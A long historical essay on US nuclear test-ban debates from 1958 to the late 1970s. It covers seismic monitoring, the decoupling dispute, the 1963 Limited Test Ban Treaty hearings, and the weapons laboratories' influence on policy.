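Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the panel also concluded that the political advantages of a ban were large and its risks small. But Killian wrote in his covering note that the panel had left policy out. PSAC did give policy advice in April, when it said that a lasting halt to testing, as soon as possible after the Hardtack tests, would be greatly to the technical advantage of the United States. American weapons were ahead, and PSAC reasoned that they would stay ahead for several years if both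 sides stopped testing but lose the lead if both continued.

Informed people could disagree about this. In October 1958 Norris Bradbury told Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, that the American lead "actually means nothing", since Soviet bombs were already large enough to destroy the biggest American cities. *Note From Gray to Goodpaster* records that conversation and includes a paper in which Eisenhower's aide Goodpaster saw no clear technical advantage to either side in suspending tests, and a considerable military disadvantage to the United States.

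### The moratorium, and a letter that might not arrive

Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and agreed on the outline of a monitoring system. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would open, provided the Soviets refrained too. All three nuclear powers rushed to carry out many tests before then.

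Officials had openly considered the laboratories' future when planning the test suspension. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from early August, Dulles preferred a 24-month suspension to a 36-month one because it would help keep people in the laboratories. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, wondered whether it could be shorter still. Killian, who had set up the Bethe panel, pointed out that the laboratories could continue useful work if the United States kept the right to fire shots too small to detect.

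By December Teller thought he was losing. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records that he visited Strauss on the 10th and said the negotiations would end in an agreement very damaging to the United States. Teller had sent a memorandum to the American delegation in Geneva, which had disregarded it, and he now meant to make a public statement. Strauss warned that he might lose the directorship of Livermore if he did, and Teller answered that he would resign if asked.

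Strauss suggested a letter to Eisenhower instead. Teller replied that the White House staff would pass it to Killian, and the president might never hear of it or get only "a brief and disparaging version". Strauss thought Teller was probably right and told him to try Goodpaster.

Eighteen months earlier, Teller had made the case for clean bombs to the president in person, but now he doubted that a letter would get through. He still had access to senior officials. In October he had spent most of a day in Nevada with Goodpaster and Gray, and he was due to see Vice President Nixon that afternoon. But he could no longer put a technical claim to Eisenhower before another scientist could check it. The memorandum is good evidence that Teller and Strauss believed Killian controlled the route to the president, but it is not evidence that Killian ever suppressed anything. Teller's readiness to resign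 also makes it harder to believe that he was protecting his own job.

He wanted to say, as Strauss wrote it down, that the latest shots had shown that tests as large as 20 kilotons could "pass undetected". Whether that was true depends on what "detection" means.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, much as an earthquake does. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through rock the way sound travels through air. Seismologists detect an event by comparing the P-wave's arrival times at several stations to work out where it began. To identify the event, they must then decide whether the source was a bomb or an earthquake. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way of doing this from the seismic record.

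An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. One clear downward first movement would therefore rule out a bomb. But the first movement is often tiny, and in a small event the background noise hides it. The waves are also weaker between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, in what seismologists call the shadow zone, because the structure of the earth's upper mantle spreads them out.

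A network could detect and locate an event without anyone knowing what it was. Inspectors would then have to visit the site, and only radioactive debris from underground would prove that the event was a nuclear test.

In the summer of 1958 all of this rested on a single nuclear explosion. The United States had fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, about 800 feet inside a Nevada mesa the previous September. The AEC first announced that seismographs had detected it no more than 250 miles away. After knowledgeable scientists protested, it revised the distance to about 2,300 miles, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan instrument had registered many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so the revised figure was also doubtful.

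### How the Geneva experts arrived at five kilotons

James Fisk, a PSAC member, led the American team at the Conference of Experts. Dulles told reporters that the team would need no political guidance. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat.

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect atmospheric tests, and said that existing earthquake stations could detect underground ones. Brown and Richard Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist, calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations if at least five had to record a readable first motion from each event. Fedorov said the Soviet Union would not accept that many. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. His network would identify 90% of events of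 five kilotons or more, but few at one kiloton. The conference adopted a version of this plan and called the system "workable and effective".

The five-kiloton threshold therefore came from a bargain over how many stations the Soviet Union would tolerate. Nobody had shown that smaller tests were harmless. McCone rightly complained in August that the government was designing a system to detect underground explosions after only one had taken place.

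Teller made the case against the agreement to Gray on 4 October, on the drive from Las Vegas to the test site. He said that everyone agreed on the facts and disagreed only about how to interpret them. The Americans had first asked for 650 stations, which might not have been enough, and had settled for 160 to 170. Teller said that a five-kiloton underground shot had a good chance of escaping detection and that a one-kiloton shot was virtually impossible to detect. Even if the stations narrowed the source to an area ten miles square, he estimated that any one drill hole would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of finding the debris.

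The drilling figure understated the difficulty of a blind search. Rainier's solid debris lay in a shell about 55 feet in radius, and a hole drilled at random in 100 square miles has roughly a 1 in 290,000 chance of hitting a target that size. In the appendices that Lay circulated, however, Brown and Bethe expected inspectors to look first for roads, unusual activity and a covered tunnel entrance rather than drill at random. They still thought proof would be hard to get.

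Teller was also wrong about hard rock. He told Gray there was some reason to think explosions in it were harder to detect. Brown and Bethe had already written that hard rock would almost certainly give a stronger signal. Later American research found that an explosion in granite produced about twice the signal of one in tuff, the soft volcanic rock around Rainier.

### What the later Hardtack shots changed

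In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States fired several more underground shots in Nevada in the Hardtack II series. Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons) gave the most useful seismic data. The first motions were harder to read than the Geneva experts had assumed. American seismologists also concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, because the best stations near it had given unusually large readings. Many more earthquakes would therefore resemble a test of any given yield. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network could identify 90% of events only from about 20 kilotons upward.

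So Teller's December warning had a basis, but it was overstated. Seismologists would have had trouble proving that a 20-kiloton shot was not an earthquake, but stations had recorded Blanca. PSAC, which had recommended a halt to tests, published the discouraging conclusion through the White House on the day Wadsworth presented it, so it is hard to argue that opponents of a ban had invented the problem.

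The estimates that followed were much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, that number had turned out to be approximately zero. Romney had estimated that there were 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide at magnitude 4 or above, but the later figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated a good network's ability to detect small events and the strength of the signal an explosion would make. All three errors favoured continued testing, but the estimates came from the air force and were based on very little data.

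Soviet and Western scientists disagreed about these data in Geneva in November and December 1959. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that they divided almost perfectly by country. No American criticised the Benioff seismograph, which the Americans had used, and no Soviet scientist defended it. The Soviets wanted to exclude readings from the shadow zone, which lowered the average magnitude, while the Americans insisted on using every reading.

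Each side then fitted a formula relating an explosion's magnitude, M, to its yield in kilotons, Y. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. The Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviets M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton test, the formulas differ by about half a unit. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so that difference greatly changes how many earthquakes are at least as strong as the test. The American formula implied 25,000 a year, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

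Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists later derived from many more explosions. They are M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for wet tuff in Nevada and M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. These formulas can be compared only roughly with estimates from 1959, because scientists then also could not agree on how to measure magnitude.

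| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, later data | Kazakhstan, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

For small tests in Nevada, the actual signal strength was about halfway between the two sides' estimates. In Kazakhstan, where it mattered more, even the Soviet formula underestimated the signal. The Soviet scientists' conclusion was too cautious for their own territory, and they had reached it by a method that the American statistician John Tukey said would make other statisticians look at its user "in a very peculiar way".

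A Soviet test in March 1960 hinted at this. The Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that it had produced as strong a signal as five kilotons would have in Nevada. Albert Latter, Richard's brother, said he did not accept the report because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. His reason was fair, but the report was probably correct. Richards and Zavales would expect both explosions to measure about magnitude 4.5.

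Working for a weapons laboratory does not explain the split of 1959, because Bethe and others in the American delegation who wanted a ban also argued, alongside Brown and Latter, that monitoring had limits. Both governments had given their scientists terms of reference. The Soviet scientists had come to defend the 1958 agreement, and the Americans had instructions to update it. If this was expert capture, both governments were responsible for it.

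### How to muffle a bomb

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms it, sending out a strong wave. If the same bomb goes off in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure is much lower by the time it reaches the walls. The rock flexes and springs back, and the wave that travels outward is much weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

In March 1958 Brown and Bethe wrote that testing in a large chamber, perhaps in a salt dome, might reduce the signal tenfold. Teller complained that the Bethe panel had ignored deliberate evasion, but its report had an appendix on the subject, which Bethe had helped to write. The complaint applied better to the Geneva experts, who had not discussed the subject. According to Barth, RAND scientists worked out a full theory later in 1958, at Teller's suggestion. Albert Latter presented the first results early in 1959. He said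 that in the best case a cavity could make the signal 300 times smaller, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one kiloton.

Killian asked a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner to review the monitoring problem. In March 1959 the panel reported that a factor of ten was more likely. It also proposed remedies, including arrays of 100 seismometers instead of ten and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98% of one-kiloton events.

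Bethe and Latter presented the theory together in Geneva that winter. Bethe later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", because it implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet scientists first replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. According to Richards and Zavales, they eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it could work in practice. Bethe wanted a ban and understood the damage the theory would do, but he defended it because he thought it was correct. His support is the best reason to think the theory was sound science, whatever Teller had hoped to gain from it.

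Experiments supported him. In Project Cowboy, the United States set off chemical explosives in salt cavities and found a large reduction, though less than 300-fold. A nuclear trial took much longer. Jacobson and Stein describe a plan to excavate a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons, which would take almost a year and cost $3.2 million. By mid-1964 the programme had spent more than that without starting to dig.

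In October 1964 the government fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in a salt dome in Mississippi, leaving a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In December 1966 it fired Sterling, a 380-ton device, inside the cavity. The signal was about 70 times weaker than the one the same explosion would have produced in solid salt. Latter's maximum was about four times the measured reduction, while the Berkner panel's estimate was about a seventh of it.

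For a five-kiloton bomb exploded at the Kazakh site without a cavity, the later formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log 5, or about 5.0. A cheat who used a cavity to make the wave 70 times smaller would reduce the magnitude by log 70, or 1.85, to about 3.1. This is only a rough guide, because the factor of 70 was measured in salt and the formula is for a different kind of rock.

| Reduction in signal | 5 kilotons, Nevada | 5 kilotons, Kazakhstan |
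|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 times (Berkner panel) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 70 times (measured in Sterling) | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 300 times (Latter's maximum) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The necessary volume is proportional to the yield, so the cavity's diameter grows with the cube root of the yield. Based on Sterling, the cheat would need a cavity about 80 metres across and would have to remove more than half a million tonnes of salt without attracting attention. That is a big job but a possible one, since salt miners can dissolve the salt with water and pump out the brine, and Brown and Bethe had written of larger salt cavities. For a 300-kiloton bomb, the cavity would have to be more than 300 metres across. Brown and Bethe had doubted that anyone could build a cavity big enough for even 50 kilotons.

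### Detection since the 1960s

Small tests conducted without a cavity to muffle them proved far easier to detect than the American experts had feared. The Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test, on 11 October 1961, had a magnitude of about 4.8, and six stations in a new American-sponsored network recorded it, as did one in Sweden. Stations beyond the shadow zone worked much better than expected. Seismologists also stopped relying on first motion alone to tell explosions from earthquakes. They learned, for example, to compare the P-wave with the slower waves that travel along the earth's surface, which are usually much weaker in explosions than in earthquakes of the same size.

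In December 1961 the United States detonated Gnome, a three-kiloton device, underground in salt in New Mexico. It produced a larger seismic signal than the five-kiloton Logan test and was detected as far away as Japan. But analysts estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed, the explosion would have passed for an earthquake.

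Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. The system that now serves the 1996 treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as Penney proposed. More than 20 of them recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Richards and Zavales expected such a network to detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. An ordinary one-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, with a magnitude of about 4.5, is well above that limit. A muffled five-kiloton test there, with a magnitude of 3.1, is at the limit, and the same test in Nevada's softer rock might go undetected without extra stations nearby.

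The United States is still trying to improve its detection of decoupled tests. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel for this purpose. NNSA (2026) said the United States had determined that China conducted a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, calls the Chinese testing "alleged". If the American finding is right, a cavity did not keep the test secret, but the dispute also shows that it is still hard to prove what caused a faint signal. The Nevada experiment does not change the estimate from Sterling, because it used no nuclear explosive and NNSA gave no figure for how much the tunnel muffled the blast.

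### How a true finding could serve delay

The laboratories and their allies were right that one explosion was too little evidence on which to base a treaty, that a cavity could hide a small test, and that inspectors would struggle to prove a violation. But these points did not settle how much risk the country should accept. Bethe and Latter agreed about the physics of the cavity but disagreed about a ban. Bethe's panel had asked whether the Soviets would dare to run a series of secret tests, while Teller asked whether a single test might go undetected, which would always be possible with a small enough bomb.

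Better monitoring could not have satisfied everyone who raised the objection. At the August 1958 meeting, Jerome Wiesner, a scientist on the White House side, asked Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, whether the Defense Department would still want to fire shots of, say, 50 tons if the 650-station network were in operation. Quarles said yes. He assumed that the Soviets would do anything the United States could not detect, and he wanted to continue every test below the detection limit, wherever it was. On that view, a better network would only have reduced the size of the permitted tests.

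The uncertainty also created a reason to set off more nuclear explosions. The Berkner panel had recommended special nuclear shots for seismic research, and the government planned some under Project Vela, its detection programme. The Soviets objected that the United States might use them to develop weapons, and they had some grounds, because the Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying weapons effects. In July 1960, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, officials proposed to use only outdated devices and let the Soviets inspect them. Nixon, who was running for president, thought September and October would be a good time politically for the shots. Eisenhower warned that the Soviets would tell the world the shots were military tests, whatever devices the United States used. The nuclear shots did not take place during the moratorium.

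The research was necessary, and much of what seismologists now know came out of it, so it is hard to call any of it a pretext. But each new doubt helped opponents of a treaty delay it, and they had little reason to resolve the doubts quickly. The scientists who wanted a ban could not honestly dismiss these doubts, because they shared most of them.

The pause lasted beyond its first year. Time reported that Eisenhower extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the AEC, and it then continued without a treaty. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing French tests and the crisis over Berlin, and on 1 September it began a very large series of atmospheric tests. Bethe later concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the pause. The United States had forbidden its laboratories even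 to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation, and it resumed testing with a small underground shot two weeks after the Soviet Union. The intelligence estimate in the Bethe panel's report had been correct. When the Soviet Union openly ended the moratorium, after three years of argument about hidden tests, it had not yet fired a nuclear shot underground.

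## Why did the 1963 treaty leave underground testing legal?

The long dispute about secret tests was mostly about underground ones. A treaty that banned every other kind would avoid the dispute and end most fallout. Teller and Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed such a treaty in July 1958, while the experts were still meeting in Geneva. Both men badly wanted testing to continue.

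### The proposal of July 1958

Libby and Teller sent their message to John McCone, the AEC's new chairman, who gave it to Dulles at a meeting on 30 July. The text is attached to a State Department (1958) record of the meeting. They wrote that people everywhere were worried about fallout, and that limiting it would remove a "most powerful objection to continued testing". They offered two plans. The first would let the United States and the Soviet Union each release the fallout from one megaton of fission a year beyond their test sites. The second would allow no fallout to leave a test site, but would let everyone test underground.

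The one-megaton ration would have rewarded clean bombs. A 10-megaton bomb that got half its energy from fission would have used five years' allowance, while one that was 95% fusion would have used half of one year's. Libby and Teller expected their proposal to let the United States keep developing tactical weapons, clean weapons and light missile warheads. The ration would also have allowed some of the explosions needed for work on missile defence. They warned that if the government offered nothing of this kind, "we may be forced by public opinion into a complete test cessation".

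The State Department disliked the idea, and Herter sent Killian a staff paper listing the objections (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*). The proposal would look like a retreat from earlier Western offers to suspend tests. It would also give the Soviet Union an easy way out of the inspections it had begun to accept, and it would not discourage other countries from building bombs. Killian replied that the State Department's plan for a suspension suited a government that wanted to ease tensions or freeze Soviet weapons, while the AEC's plan suited one that wanted to keep developing weapons and partly address public concern about fallout. In late August Eisenhower offered a complete suspension instead.

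The 1963 treaty closely resembles Libby and Teller's second plan. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The text appears in the CIA Reading Room's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test* (1963), a reprint of Senate proceedings. The treaty is stricter than the 1958 plan about space, where it bans tests whether or not they cause fallout. It is looser about debris, which may leave the test site if it stays inside the country. Its preamble also commits the parties to seek an end to all nuclear weapon tests, the outcome Libby and Teller had hoped to prevent.

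The documents show this resemblance but no evidence of influence. The idea had other sources. The State Department's 1958 draft said that if the United States ever resumed testing after a suspension, it would do so underground. Glenn Seaborg's *A Chemist in the White House* reports that Eisenhower told his science advisers in May 1959 that the government had seriously considered an atmospheric ban a few years earlier and now treated it as a "fall-back" position. By 1963 Teller was the best-known opponent of the treaty.

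### From a complete ban to a partial one

Kennedy wanted a comprehensive ban, but the talks stalled over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961, recalls that the United States had started at 20 inspections and seemed willing to accept perhaps eight. Khrushchev at one time seemed willing to accept two or three. American seismologists had greatly overestimated how many Soviet earthquakes would look like bombs, so the United States probably needed fewer inspections than it thought. But Soviet leaders believed that the Americans wanted inspections so they could spy, and many Americans believed that the Soviets would cheat without them.

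On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out all inspections and offered instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to seek a comprehensive ban or, failing that, a limited treaty like one the West had already drafted. Harriman could not get a comprehensive ban, but he completed the limited treaty in 12 days. To secure a right of withdrawal, he gave up an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions that Livermore had wanted for Plowshare.

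A comprehensive treaty would also have had trouble in the Senate, where ratification takes two-thirds of those voting. In May Senator Thomas Dodd and others had introduced a resolution in favour of offering the Soviet Union a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the sea. In June William Foster, the government's disarmament director, predicted that the Senate would approve a test ban but said "It would be tough" (Meisler 1963, *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*). Seaborg favoured a ban, although he headed the agency that owned the weapons laboratories. He later called his part "a double game" because he nudged the government towards a ban while warning it against positions that would alienate the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

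Nineteen senators voted against even the limited treaty, and 15 more could have defeated it. Several influential supporters were reluctant, so a treaty that also banned underground tests might well have failed. But the Senate never had to vote on one, because Khrushchev had already refused the inspections that Kennedy needed.

### What the weapons scientists told the Senate

All four men who had directed Livermore since it opened testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings in August, and they split evenly. Herbert York and Harold Brown, who had each gone on to run research at the Defense Department, supported the treaty. Teller and John Foster, the director at the time, opposed it. Norris Bradbury, who still ran Los Alamos, and George Kistiakowsky, who had followed Killian as Eisenhower's science adviser, also supported the treaty, while Lewis Strauss opposed it. F.A.S.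 Newsletter's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) gives a detailed but not neutral account of the testimony. Its publisher, the Federation of American Scientists, supported the treaty and sent its own witnesses, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had earlier opposed a ban.

The opponents argued mainly about missile defence. The interceptors of the time were designed to destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions, and the opponents said that perfecting such a system would require atmospheric tests. They also wanted to find out whether American warheads could get through a Soviet defence and whether American missile sites would survive an attack, and to develop very large bombs like those the Soviet Union had tested.

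Teller told the senators there was a good chance that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had produced a "decisive lead". He said Khrushchev had agreed to sign because he "now knows how to defend himself". Teller said the Soviet Union might install a missile defence, renounce the treaty in a day and spend the next week setting off 100 to 500 explosions to check that the defence worked. He thought the United States would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months. He said the Soviets "will have won the world" if they found the results satisfactory.

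Brown answered that the hard parts of missile defence were spotting warheads early, telling them from decoys and tracking many objects at once. He said most of these problems had "little or nothing to do with further nuclear testing". York argued that an attacker could improve missiles faster than a defender could improve interceptors, and compared the contest to a race between a hare and a tortoise. Kistiakowsky pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so the 90-day wait before the United States could legally withdraw from the treaty would hardly matter.

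Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, agreed with the treaty's opponents that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombs of tens of megatons, but said the United States had repeatedly decided not to build them because smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources. He also conceded that underground tests could show how radiation would affect a warhead but not the full effects of blast. He thought decoys and large numbers of missiles would make up for the uncertainty. His main military argument for the treaty was that it would prolong American superiority.

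Later events mostly supported Brown and York. In 1971 the United States tested a warhead for its Spartan interceptor underground in Alaska. The yield was slightly less than five megatons, and Burr lists the test as the largest American underground one. The Soviet Union never carried out the sudden series of tests that Teller had described, and its missile defence protected only the area around Moscow. But McNamara's concession about blast shows that the opponents had raised a real technical problem.

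In 1963 Teller opposed terms very like those he had proposed in 1958. He could fairly say that circumstances had changed, since the Soviet Union had carried out two large series of tests and missile defence had become more urgent. But in 1958 a treaty that allowed underground tests might have saved the programme from a complete halt, whereas in 1963 it would ban tests that the United States was free to carry out. Both times he favoured the option that allowed more testing, and either his view of the Soviet threat or his attachment to the work could explain that.

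Few senators seem to have voted on Teller's word alone. During the debate, one senator said that every witness but Teller believed the United States had the better nuclear weapons, adding that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller" (CIA Reading Room, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). A subcommittee under Senator John Stennis wrote the most important report against the treaty, which quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

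### The promises that went with the treaty

The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the senators that the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable". But they would support it only if the government promised four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories, with research that would attract and keep good scientists
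- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better detection of foreign tests

The correspondence appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, promised that underground testing would proceed at a pace that would "exploit to the fullest" what the laboratories could do, and that the government would expand them if they could not do enough. Kennedy repeated the main promises in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 10 September, writing that the government would maintain "strong weapons laboratories in a vigorous program of weapons development".

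In October the AEC told Congress that it was raising that year's operating budget for weapons from $688 million to $783 million. Within that total, funding for underground testing rose from $88 million to $130.6 million, and funding for staying ready to test in the atmosphere rose from $6 million to $73.2 million. The AEC also asked for 12 construction projects, including a radiochemistry building and a larger cafeteria at Livermore.

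At a closed hearing on 31 October, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked what some of these buildings had to do with the treaty. The budget office had turned down one of them, a health laboratory at Los Alamos, in earlier years. General Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's weapons division, said the country had decided to improve the buildings partly to signal to the staff that "weapons work is still important". Representative John Anderson asked whether the AEC was "just resurrecting things" to take advantage of the treaty. Betts replied that the laboratory was justified on its own merits, and Bradbury said his staff needed it for protection from radiation and toxic chemicals.

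The laboratories clearly gained from the bargain, but their leaders did not act as if they wanted only money. By 20 August Kennedy had met both Foster and Bradbury and was publicly promising to keep the laboratories "activated and vital", yet Foster opposed the treaty. In October S. P. Schwartz, the president of Sandia, said he did not need a $1.4 million test track to keep his best staff. When the committee's vice chairman, Chet Holifield, doubted that the laboratories could carry out all the tests in the new plan, Bradbury said he would not fire shots that were "not well thought out". Seaborg thought the plan probably called for more tests than the laboratories would want.

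### Cleaner air and more tests

About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after 1963. The Arms Control Association's tally gives these figures:

| Years | US tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–50 | 6 | 1 |
| 1951–58 | 188 | 24 |
| 1959–60 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 106 | 53 |
| 1963 | 47 | 47 |
| 1964–70 | 314 | 45 |
| 1971–92 | 369 | 17 |

In the seven years after 1963 the United States tested almost twice as often as it had in the eight years up to the moratorium. Frequent underground testing had begun when the moratorium ended in 1961, so the treaty did not cause that increase. The promised expansion did not produce more tests at first, with 45 in 1964 and 38 in 1965, so Holifield's doubts look justified. Foster had told the committee that the number of development tests in a given range of yields was a good guide to the level of effort. By that measure,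 the level of effort in the weapons programme stayed about the same after the treaty.

As a public-health measure, the treaty did what its supporters hoped. The F.A.S. Newsletter reported in the month of the Senate vote that the 1962 tests had produced as much fallout as all earlier tests combined. In May 1963 American milk contained almost twice as much radioactive strontium as a year before, though still far less than the official limit. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, but France and China refused to sign and tested there for years afterward. Technical insiders helped to get the treaty through the Senate, because Brown, York and Bradbury had the same secret knowledge as Teller and could answer his arguments. But the treaty passed with 14 votes to spare, so it is hard to say that their testimony decided the outcome.

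A less flattering reading is that the treaty removed the public's main reason to object to testing and let the weapons programme continue out of sight. Libby and Teller had recommended limits on fallout for almost the same reason, and the Joint Chiefs had made continued testing a condition of their support. But Livermore's director fought the treaty, so the laboratories are unlikely to have designed it to protect themselves. Kennedy also did not give up a comprehensive ban to get the treaty, because Khrushchev had refused the inspections that such a ban required.

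The drawback came later, when fear of fallout no longer generated support for a comprehensive ban. Burr found that discussion of such a ban revived under President Johnson but did not go far, and that Johnson cared about it mainly for its public-relations value. The Pentagon strongly opposed a ban because it wanted to keep testing warheads for a new kind of missile that could attack several targets at once.

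## How did the laboratories help defeat a comprehensive ban under Carter and Reagan?

President Nixon cared even less than Johnson about a comprehensive ban. Soviet leaders tried to interest him in one in 1974, but he mainly wanted a treaty to sign at that summer's summit, so the two governments hastily negotiated the 150-kiloton threshold treaty. Jimmy Carter did want a comprehensive ban. He had made the spread of nuclear weapons a central issue in his 1976 campaign, and early in his presidency he called for an end to all nuclear tests, but he left office without a test ban treaty. Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, later said that he and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had influenced Carter.

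The government papers Burr collected support a more modest version of Agnew's claim. The laboratories helped scale back the ban Carter sought, but they had powerful allies, and Carter still wanted a treaty after he learned of their objections.

### The directors' advice in 1977

In March 1977 Representative Jack Kemp sent Agnew and Batzel the same list of questions about a comprehensive ban. Both replied in April, and their letters appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), the record of hearings on the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The two directors gave similar advice but differed on the important question of how long existing weapons would last.

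| Question | Agnew, Los Alamos | Batzel, Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| What size of Soviet test could the United States verify from outside, if the Soviets did not try to hide it? | About 5–10 kilotons in hard rock | A few kilotons in hard rock, 10–20 in softer ground |
| How long would the ability to design weapons last without tests? | No more than a few years | It would decay within a few years |
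| Could existing weapons be kept in order without tests? | Yes, for at least ten years, with enough money and materials | It would be very difficult to stay confident in them |
| When should the country accept further limits on testing? | After real cuts in Soviet missiles and conventional forces | Once it was clear what arms control the Soviets would agree to |

Agnew, a laboratory director who opposed a ban, wrote that the stockpile could survive one for ten years if materials were unrestricted and non-nuclear testing was adequate. He also warned that when a fault did appear, there might be nobody left with the experience to judge it. His estimate was inconvenient for his own position, which is a reason to think he believed it.

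Batzel was gloomier. He wrote that the laboratories could in theory rebuild an ageing weapon exactly as they had first built it, but that in practice somebody always changed something, because an old material had become unavailable or safety rules had tightened. He also thought that technical people who never saw experimental results would "eventually become unable to recognize that they are becoming incompetent". This argument was plausible, but it meant that almost no good news from the laboratories could count against it, since a laboratory whose designers had lost their competence might still report, some years into a ban, that they were competent.

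Agnew and Batzel made less alarming claims about detection than Teller had in 1958. Agnew thought that secret Soviet tests below five or ten kilotons had little military importance, but he worried that they would keep Soviet designers in practice while American designers gradually left for other work. Batzel estimated that the United States could probably identify tests down to one or two kilotons in any kind of rock if the Soviets let it place seismic stations of its own design on their territory. He added that a country determined to cheat could still hide an occasional explosion of up to tens of kilotons in a large cavity or during an earthquake.

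Agnew and Batzel testified to the Senate committee on 8 September. The Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve the threshold treaty, but Agnew said that if he were advising the president, he would suggest waiting for two other agreements first. He wanted a meaningful one from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which dealt with long-range missiles and bombers, and another on conventional forces in Europe. His expertise in warhead design gave him no special authority on these foreign-policy questions. Batzel told the senators that he would keep to technical matters. In his letter to Kemp, however, he too had recommended against further limits until the Soviets' position was clearer.

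Agnew reminded the committee that he had flown on the Hiroshima mission, and he said that arms control would move faster if the world's leaders had to watch a multi-megaton explosion every five years. He still opposed further limits on testing because he thought better American weapons made up for larger Soviet forces.

Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the hearing, asked how a comprehensive ban would affect the laboratories' workload. Agnew replied that the relevant question was whether the country wanted to be able to design nuclear weapons. When Pell asked again, Agnew said that weapons made up less than half of Los Alamos's work, and that between a fifth and a third of the weapons work was directly connected with specific tests. By those figures, at most about a sixth of the laboratory's work was at risk, and Agnew added that closer inspection of old weapons might have to replace some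 of it. Batzel thought that Livermore would need to keep 60% to 80% of its existing effort just to look after the stockpile.

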